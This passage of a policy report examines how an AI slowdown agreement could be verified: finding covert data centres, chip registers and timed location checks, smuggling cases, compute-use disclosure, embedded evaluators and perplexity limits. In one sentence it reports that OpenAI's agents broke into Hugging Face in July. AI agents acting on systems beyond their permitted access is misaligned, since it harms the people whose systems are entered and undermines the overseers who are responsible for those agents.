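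Koopmanschap and Barten apply the subtraction to the world's frontier chips. Public sources link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest. That would leave around a million chips without a known owner. This is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is ten times the size of the example.

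### Smaller sites and scattered training

The signal weakens quickly as sites get smaller. The table uses the same assumptions as the example and adds Koopmanschap and Barten's description of what each size of site looks like.

| H100 chips | Power | FLOP in 90 days | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 × 10²⁶ | Very large halls, a substation, rows of generators and cooling towers |
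| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 3 × 10²³ | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Smaller data centres also have more lookalikes. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much too. Even a site with 1,000 chips could exceed the strictest proposed limit, $10^{24}$ FLOP, in about a month.

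A state can avoid building one large, visible data centre by connecting many small ones. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that new training methods could let developers do frontier-scale training without a large data centre, and that regulations must provide a way to detect this. Suppose a state uses 100 sites with 1,000 chips each. If little efficiency is lost, the sites together do nearly the same work as one site with 100,000 chips, but no single site stands out in a satellite image or a utility's records.

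More sites also mean more leases, deliveries, technicians and data links, any of which could reveal the operation. If each of 100 sites had a 3% chance of being exposed during the run, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being exposed would be $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. With a 1% chance per site, it would be 63%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several detection methods together make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. The institute has also drafted a treaty that relies on this conclusion.

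However, monitors who found one site with 1,000 chips would have found only 1% of the project, and the host government could call it a university cluster. To show a violation, the monitors would have to connect it to the other 99 sites.

### How large a secret project might be

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a hypothetical deal in 2029 between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

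In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate was 1.5 million, before any allowance for later detection. The storyline gives the secret project about 500,000, which would draw about 440 megawatts even at the efficiency of a B200. Chips made in 2029 would presumably need less power, but the project would probably still have to use many sites or disguise large ones as legal facilities.

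The team is optimistic mainly because a secret project would advance slowly. About half of the scenario's chips are used for AI research, roughly 200 times as many as the secret project has. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a post about open questions, gives the team's best guess that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power (80% range 3.5 to 8). If each further factor of ten slowed it by the same ratio, a project with 1/200 of the computing power would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120.

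That extrapolation is only a rough guide. Larsen traces most of the uncertainty to the current rate of software progress. A secret team that found better algorithms would need fewer chips, and it could also start from a stolen model. A secret project's slowness is also less reassuring if the legal projects have paused, as they do for part of the scenario, because even a slow project then gains on them.

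Larsen writes that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. In reply to critics, the team said that someone would very likely detect a project of this size at some point. But its strong confidence that no covert project would exist by 2040 depended on better lie detectors and on ways to verify AI work without exposing secrets. One participant in the wider discussion estimated a chance of over 70% that espionage would uncover a secret project in a world that had also dismantled its chip industry. These estimates are all judgements, since no state is known to have tried to hide an AI project from treaty monitors.

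### Intercepts and insiders

Most of the methods so far detect a building or a purchase. Intercepted messages and hacked computers could also show what the people inside are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that intelligence services direct such operations at AI developers, data centres and chip makers. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found weaknesses throughout the American industry, which is some reason to think these operations could succeed. But a site built for secrecy would probably have better defences and fewer outside connections than a commercial one.

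A large secret site also needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it, as Saddam Hussein's son-in-law revealed Iraq's weapons programmes. Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on information from people like these.

Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to give staff an incentive to report violations, but to be narrow enough that they don't encourage leaking in general. They also discuss how to protect staff from a state that tries to silence them. Officials could also interview several engineers separately about the same project and look for contradictions. The rival would have to agree to make the engineers available, but would not have to open any buildings. Better lie detection might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. National intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the rival's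 consent.

These three layers could start soonest because they require no new chips or sensors, and governments have run whistleblower programmes, interviewed weapons scientists and recruited spies before.

Their reliability is much harder to judge. If $n$ people know about a violation and each has a probability $p$ of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

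$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each of 500 insiders has a 0.5% chance ($p$) of reporting the programme, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If $p$ is only 0.05%, it falls to 22%. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a secret programme in a state that punishes leaks severely, because the programmes that stayed secret are missing from the historical record. The calculation also assumes that insiders decide independently, which they would not. The state would choose people it considered loyal, watch them and tell most of them only what their own job required. An engineer might not know that the work was illegal.

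AI may make human sources more valuable relative to technical ones, but also harder to keep. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so that human sources become more important. It adds that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a spy will meet a source.

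### From finding a site to proving a violation

Finding a large data centre does not show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or mining cryptocurrency. Nuclear monitoring has the same problem. Stanford HAI notes that no automatic method can tell from images whether a suspected site is making weapons. The evidence is even more ambiguous under water. A sensor might pick up the hum of a seabed data centre's transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency. The sensor would also usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters.

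Negotiators can make violations easier to prove by requiring states to declare every large cluster of AI chips. An undeclared cluster is then a violation whatever it runs, so monitors only have to show that the chips are there. That would usually still take a visit, so outside evidence is probably most useful as grounds for requesting one.

To make the request persuasive, the accusing state may have to reveal how it knows. If only 20 people knew a detail in the accusation, the rival can limit its search for the source to them. If the detail came from an intercepted call, the rival will stop using that line. The accuser can keep its evidence secret, but then other governments have to take its word, which Baker and colleagues count as a weakness of national intelligence. Many governments also remember that in February 2003 the United States wrongly told the UN Security Council that intercepts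 and satellite images proved Iraq was hiding weapons.

The accuser can get around this by using the secret source only to decide where to look. A tip from an engineer could lead analysts to check a particular valley, and they might find cooling towers there in images that anyone can buy. The accuser could then publish those images without mentioning the engineer, although the rival might still wonder why someone had looked there.

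Finding a second source takes time, and the training run in the example lasts only 90 days. If confirming the tip, finding evidence that could be published and negotiating access each took a month, inspectors would arrive as the training finished. They would have a much better chance of arriving in time if someone had noticed the site during construction.

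## Tracking where AI chips are

If monitors tracked every AI chip from the factory onwards, they would notice that the chips in a secret data centre were missing, even if no satellite had photographed the building. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this would probably work better than searching for buildings, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

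Researchers propose counting chips more often than anything else, because few firms can make them and a large AI project needs many. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so monitors would know where to start. The count can be less exact than a count of plutonium, since nobody can do much with ten stolen chips.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

No government or international body keeps a complete register of AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one that would record each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and every transfer. A chip would pass through it in five steps:

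1. At production, the factory gives the chip a serial number and a secret digital key, and reports the chip to the register. A state could cheat by running undeclared machines inside a declared factory, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms.
2. At sale, the seller and the buyer both report the transfer. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many go through server makers, distributors and small resellers, so a chip may change hands several times before anyone switches it on.
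3. At installation, the owner reports the address, and monitors can check it remotely or in person. Until then the chip is in a box and cannot answer any remote check.
4. At resale, both parties report again. If they keep quiet, the next check will look for the chip at its old address.
5. At disposal, the owner has to show that the chip is really out of use. Otherwise a state could report working chips as broken and move them to a secret site.

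Large numbers of chips will need disposal. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because of faults. At that rate, about 90,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would be replaced each year, nearly enough for a secret site of 100,000. Many more will leave service when their owners upgrade.

Inspectors can test the register by visiting a data centre and comparing serial numbers. A cheaper test is to ask for chips at random. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send the selected chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a customer had diverted 10% of its chips, the chance that a request for 30 would include at least one diverted chip is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. A smuggler might still meet the deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to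 Singapore takes about four hours, but would have to pull the right chip out of a working server and get it back through customs unnoticed.

### Timing a chip's reply

Remote location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. If the reply takes $t$ seconds, and the chip spends $p$ of those seconds on the signature, its distance $d$ from the landmark satisfies

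$$d \le \frac{c\,(t-p)}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the signal spends 6 milliseconds travelling, the chip is within 900 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore landmark in less than 17 milliseconds, however good its connection.

A slow reply proves much less, because the owner may have added the delay or the network may be busy. Signals also travel through glass fibre at about two-thirds the speed of light, and rarely in a straight line. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how monitors could allow for this by converting typical internet delays into distances and combining the results from several landmarks. This gives a more precise estimate, but it also lets a cheat make a distant chip look close by using a fast private line.

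The result is an approximate position, which may not show which country the chip is in. A circle with a radius of 900 kilometres around Hanoi includes the Chinese city of Guangzhou, and smugglers have moved Nvidia chips to China through Vietnam. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near countries where diversion is likely, because chips can be located more precisely from nearby landmarks. They cite estimates of under $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is very little compared with the price of the chips.

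### If someone extracts the key

The check verifies a chip's key rather than the chip itself. Suppose a smuggler extracts the key from a chip in Singapore, copies it to an ordinary computer in the same hall and sends the chip to Shenzhen. The computer returns the right signature on time, so the register still lists the chip in Singapore. Adding more landmarks would not help, because the computer is where the chip should be.

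*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Such attackers could read the key with laboratory equipment such as ion beams and laser microscopes. Because each chip has its own key, they would have to repeat the work for every chip. That might be too much work for a small smuggler, but a state could probably afford it. If extraction cost $3,000 a chip, it would add only 10% to the price of a $30,000 chip.

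Tee and Happel instead propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy to another computer. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they update it varies from chip to chip, and a new random input produces a new order, so a cheat cannot replay an old answer. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

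The method is far from ready, because a test on 24 chips is weak evidence that it could tell millions apart, or that a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages or heats up. Each run is also slow, at about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel acknowledge that a cheat might overclock the chip to finish early. Finishing 1% early would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in glass fibre to travel another 2,900 kilometres and back, so the chip could still be in Shenzhen.

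A sealed case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it would protect the key more directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing such a case, with a small secure processor inside, would take one to two years, and that producing it in quantity and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. Each side would have to trust that the other had not built in a secret way around it.

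### What a location gives away

A location check alone is less intrusive than a data-centre inspection. It reveals the chip's identity and rough position, but nothing about the model it is training or the customers it serves. A full register is more sensitive, because it would show how much computing power each company, government and army owns.

The check's narrowness also limits what it can detect. A registered chip may be in the right building and still be training a banned model. Its user may also be in another country, because a company can rent chips over the internet without importing any. So a register mainly helps with the last of Baker and colleagues' four subgoals, the search for undeclared hardware. For the other three, it gives monitors a list of places they would have to check.

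Nvidia now offers tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, it records each chip's location, how busy the chip is, how much power it draws and how much data passes between chips, and sends all this to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The measurements other than location are useful to data-centre managers, but a rival could use them to work out when a laboratory was training a large model, so a version used for a treaty would have to leave them out.

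### Smuggling in late 2026

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it already has a reason to find out where they go, but the results so far are not encouraging. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). A year earlier he had said that the company had found "no diversion".

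Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore buyer that C4ADS had investigated. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates the listing to June 2025, five months before Huang's statement. Huang testified that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

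Huang said the chips go astray "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". This is self-serving, but it does describe the supply chain. Nvidia is generally not responsible under American law for what happens to its chips after a distributor resells them, unless it knows that the reseller means to divert them. Nvidia therefore has limited reason to investigate closely where they go.

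On-site inspectors can be fooled. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the group had already shipped the real servers and put non-working replicas in their place, with copied labels and serial numbers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspections and remote location checks are much stronger together than either is alone. A remote check would have exposed these replicas, because a non-working server cannot produce the cryptographic signature the check requires. A copied key would defeat the remote check, but an inspector who opened the rack would find an ordinary computer where the chip should be.

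Nobody has a reliable total for the smuggling, and the top of Epoch AI's range for China is more than five times the bottom. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office refers to at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of over $100 million each. The bill, which Rounds introduced, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

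### The Chip Security Act

Congress's main response is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. An early House version, on the House Rules Committee's website (2025), would have required every advanced chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location before it could be exported. Later versions are looser. The one that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the commerce secretary waive some of the rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

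The act is close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still have to pass the final bill, as they have every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The choice matters because a paper inventory is much easier to falsify than a signed and timed reply.

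Nvidia has begun tracking chips before the law requires it. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (specialist AI chip rental companies) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. It will also inspect some sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about one in 200 of the world's frontier chips. Customers install and manage the software themselves, which reassures honest customers but also makes the tracking easier to evade.

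### How Beijing reacted

China objected to tracking before any law required it. In July 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, which American rules had blocked since April. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents. In its statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technologies as mature.

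Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors for remote control. Beijing may also have had a commercial motive, since some commentators thought strong demand for the H20 was hurting sales of Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. But the worry about hidden functions is still reasonable. Fleet Intelligence tracks chips and cannot disable them, but a later update from the same supplier could in principle add that ability.

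Relations over chips have worsened since. In January 2026 the United States agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 chip case by case, with security conditions, but by November Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China. Beijing called that month's American restrictions "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

### What Washington asked of its partners

Countries that want American chips and are not rivals of the United States have accepted more. Saudi Arabia had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips. In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered extending this approach to the whole world. The draft rules, which Reuters saw and The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes, set conditions that grew with the size of the order:

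- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that stopped anyone linking them into a larger cluster.
- A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from American export-control officials.
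- For 200,000 or more, officials were considering a demand for security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

The US government withdrew the draft rules on 13 March 2026 without giving reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an official said that discussions had only been preliminary. Individual deals, such as the Saudi one, still use this approach. In November a narrower rule required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which the US government considers likely smuggling routes. It also gave overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies 90 days to obtain licences, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

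These arrangements show that governments will admit inspectors in return for something they badly want. The Senate's version of the Chip Security Act explicitly suggests that better tracking could bring partners larger and faster shipments. But the exchange works because the United States can refuse to sell, and the access is one-way, since Saudi officials don't get to count chips in the United States. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, suspected that the March draft was partly a way to gain leverage over allies, and the demand for investment makes that hard to dismiss.

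### Chips that no American scheme covers

Chips sold before tracking began are still in use. A Chinese satellite company was reported in December 2026 to have trained an image-analysis model on sixteen Nvidia A800s (Hürriyet Daily News, *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*). Nvidia had not sold the A800 since 2023. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works on the H100's generation and later ones, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newest generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

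If the worry is a secret project overtaking legal ones, this gap will partly close as new chips outnumber old ones, because a million old H100s will be a small share of the world's computing power in a few years. But the gap will remain if the agreement sets a fixed compute threshold. A million H100s could still perform about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days, above every training limit that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, no matter how many newer chips existed. Countries would have to declare their old chips and let inspectors count them.

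Chinese-made chips are the larger gap in the long run. Nvidia cannot put its software on a Huawei Ascend, and the Chip Security Act applies only to exports from the United States. Export controls make this gap harder to close because they give Chinese buyers more reason to choose domestic chips. The controls may well slow China's AI development, but they also shift more of its computing power to chips that American suppliers cannot track.

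### From a supplier's tracking to mutual monitoring

Covering more customers is not enough to turn a supplier's tracking into mutual monitoring. The data goes only to Nvidia and the Commerce Department, and it excludes chips inside the United States, the ones China would most want to know about. China would therefore learn nothing from it about the leading laboratories.

It also guards only against a customer lying to the manufacturer, which is what American export officials worry about. In an agreement between rivals, the manufacturer's government might cheat too. Washington could order Nvidia to leave a batch of chips off the register, or to give two chips the same key so that one could respond to checks for both. China would need its own evidence of how many chips left the factory, and the United States would need the same for Huawei's chips. Most advanced processors are made in Taiwan,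 which Beijing claims as its territory, so even deciding who may count chips at the factories would be a serious diplomatic problem.

A mutual scheme would therefore need a register that neither government controls and that covers both sides' domestic chips. Each country could run its own landmarks, but they would have to be close enough to the other's data centres to give a useful position. Both would have to inspect the tracking device to confirm that it cannot switch a chip off. As under Daley's agreement, China would also want a promise that Washington would not use the register to enforce its export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building up to an agreement in stages, starting with chip identities and a shared registry and later adding safeguards on the chips themselves. That order seems right, because counting and random inspections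 can start with existing technology, while nobody yet has a key that both sides could trust.

American export enforcement is still useful preparation for monitoring an agreement. It is testing location checks on real customers who have strong reasons to evade them, and it has already shown how inspectors can mistake a replica for a server. But an agreement with China would need a different political bargain. Saudi Arabia accepts checks because it wants to buy chips, while China would accept them only if it could check American chips in return, which no bill before Congress offers.

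## Disclosure of computing use among a few competing companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with each other, but they are subject to the same courts, which should make it easier for them to check on each other than it is for rival states. Their leaders have also begun to talk about slowing AI development together, which gives each company a reason to want proof that the others are slowing down.

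### A letter, an essay and an accord

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040* scenario starts with a deal between the United States and China, suggested in reply that domestic rules might come first and grow into an international agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues doubted that the benefits of pacing clearly outweigh the downsides, but still wanted the government to prepare for it, partly by speeding up work on verification.

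On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call the same day. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, and later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

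The White House accord followed at the end of September. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Its one page sets out four layers of control for each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
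- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also promise to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord does not mention slowing down or disclosing how they use their chips.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges it by the stricter standard of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, for which its author used to negotiate. The committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, which gives them no commitment to break. They use the word "will" only near the end, where they promise to meet. Nothing in the text changes their commercial incentive to keep pushing ahead.

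Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI policy, expects the companies to comply anyway, because the four layers are so basic that no company would want to admit lacking them. But OpenAI already had a board committee of this kind when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Mowshowitz says either nobody kept the committee properly informed or it failed to act.

### Logging every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen published on 17 November 2026, proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute between research and serving customers, and let outsiders audit that division. A company can slow its research without switching off any chips by using more of them to serve customers. It keeps earning money, and the change is visible in how it divides its compute.

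The company first builds a database that accounts for every hour each chip works. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the type of work (research, answering customers, internal use of AI models, or monitoring). Research entries also name the person responsible and link to the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies the agent and lists any further jobs that this job started. Agents now launch much of the work themselves, and an auditor needs these links to trace it to its purpose. The company has agreed not to keep the text of some customers' conversations, so for these the database records only how much text the model processed.

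The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the workloads. "Capabilities" work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes running experiments on algorithms, preparing data and training new models. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle because of faults, spare machines or racks not yet in use.

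Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The total for capabilities is 66%, including customer work that feeds into training, because that work also improves future models. In a companion example of a company that is pacing itself, this total is 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

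The first set of shares looks realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent about $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that at least 66% of it went to training, research and internal use. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own calculation, the company used 6% of its research compute for safety work in one week of July. The corresponding share in the example is 4 parts in 68, also about 6%.

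In the third step the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as something other than capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 5% of the compute in that class went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 79% of the time, and six samples over three months would almost certainly include one. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

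The fourth step is the outside audit, in which a third party checks the published figures.

Shares alone can mislead when a company's total compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, if a company cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20%, the amount of compute it used for capabilities would return to its earlier level in ten months. A real slowdown would require either a falling share or a limit on total compute, so auditors would have to check the total as well.

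### Why a slowdown makes cheating more likely

When the only purpose of disclosure is openness, a company gains little by lying about how it divides its computing between research and other work. But under an agreed slowdown, every chip it secretly keeps on research gives it an advantage over rivals that have moved theirs to other work. Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version of their plan is not robust enough to verify a slowdown.

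Dean and Larsen describe several loopholes. Work may go unlogged, a company may have research done on someone else's computers, or staff may misclassify capabilities work. The last two can happen without anyone intending to deceive. If managers reward teams for keeping the capabilities share down, researchers will tend to describe borderline projects as safety work. Dean and Larsen also consider executives who lie, and conspiracies that executives don't know about. As a partial answer, they recommend that each report state explicitly that the company is not using the loopholes that worry them most, so that anyone who signs it is making a definite claim.

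They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. An auditor would probably find omissions easier to deal with than misclassification. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the period gives the total chip-hours, all of which should appear in the log as either work or idle time. No similar calculation can show whether a project is safety research or capabilities research.

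Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported a capabilities share of 20% might actually be using 26%. It would then have 30% more research compute than an honest rival of the same size, but its share would still have fallen a great deal from 66%.

The same 6% error would be far too large for checking a ban on individual training runs. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and 6% of that is about 71,000. Running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, that much hardware could perform about $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative"). The error could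 therefore hide the training of two leading models.

To avoid part of the classification problem, AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company could still do capabilities research with that 25%, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work. However, researchers might avoid using their company's newest models and code in work they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety research minimum at about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the minimum if the arrangement worked.

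### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei's plan relies more on independent evaluators than on a published number. Its first step would place them inside AI companies and give them lasting access, similar to an employee's, to internal systems, training and safety practices, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei gives Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, as an example of a suitable organisation.

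Evaluators like these could notice things that a compute log doesn't record. A log might show that a team used 50,000 chip-hours on "robustness tests", but an evaluator who attended the team's meetings would know whether the team was really trying to make the model better at coding. Evaluators could also learn about plans before any chips were running.

METR has already tried something similar at Anthropic, which invited it to review internal data, gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of progress, and let it interview researchers. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, but accepted that heavy redactions made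 its work harder for others to check. Anthropic had removed details of what was driving the speedup to protect commercial secrets and to avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows a mild form of the transparency–security trade-off. Anthropic could show METR far more than it would show OpenAI, because it trusted METR to keep secrets. Outsiders then had to trust METR and accept that Anthropic had chosen the evaluator and decided on the redactions. This was reasonable for a first attempt, but a rival that is giving up revenue to slow down would want more assurance. At the least, the company under review should not be able to choose its evaluator alone or end the access when it becomes inconvenient.

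No outsider is in place to confirm Anthropic's account of its own pause. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, although safety work would be exempt. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. The company also decides which projects count as safety work. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's schedules and clusters could quite easily check the delay, but would have more trouble checking whether exempt projects were really safety work.

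### Perplexity as a speed limit

Compute shares describe what a company puts into research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to measure what comes out. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

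$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. Lower is better. A loss of 0.9 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 41%, taking the geometric mean.

Under the proposal, companies would agree on a level of perplexity, along with other measurements, and would not go below it until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November and suggested that the first limit depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman has also said the meetings promised in the White House accord would be a good place to discuss the idea.

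Perplexity has one clear advantage over counting chips: it reflects better training algorithms, even if a company uses no more compute. In principle, it also takes little work to check. An auditor could run each company's model on a secret collection of text and report a single number.

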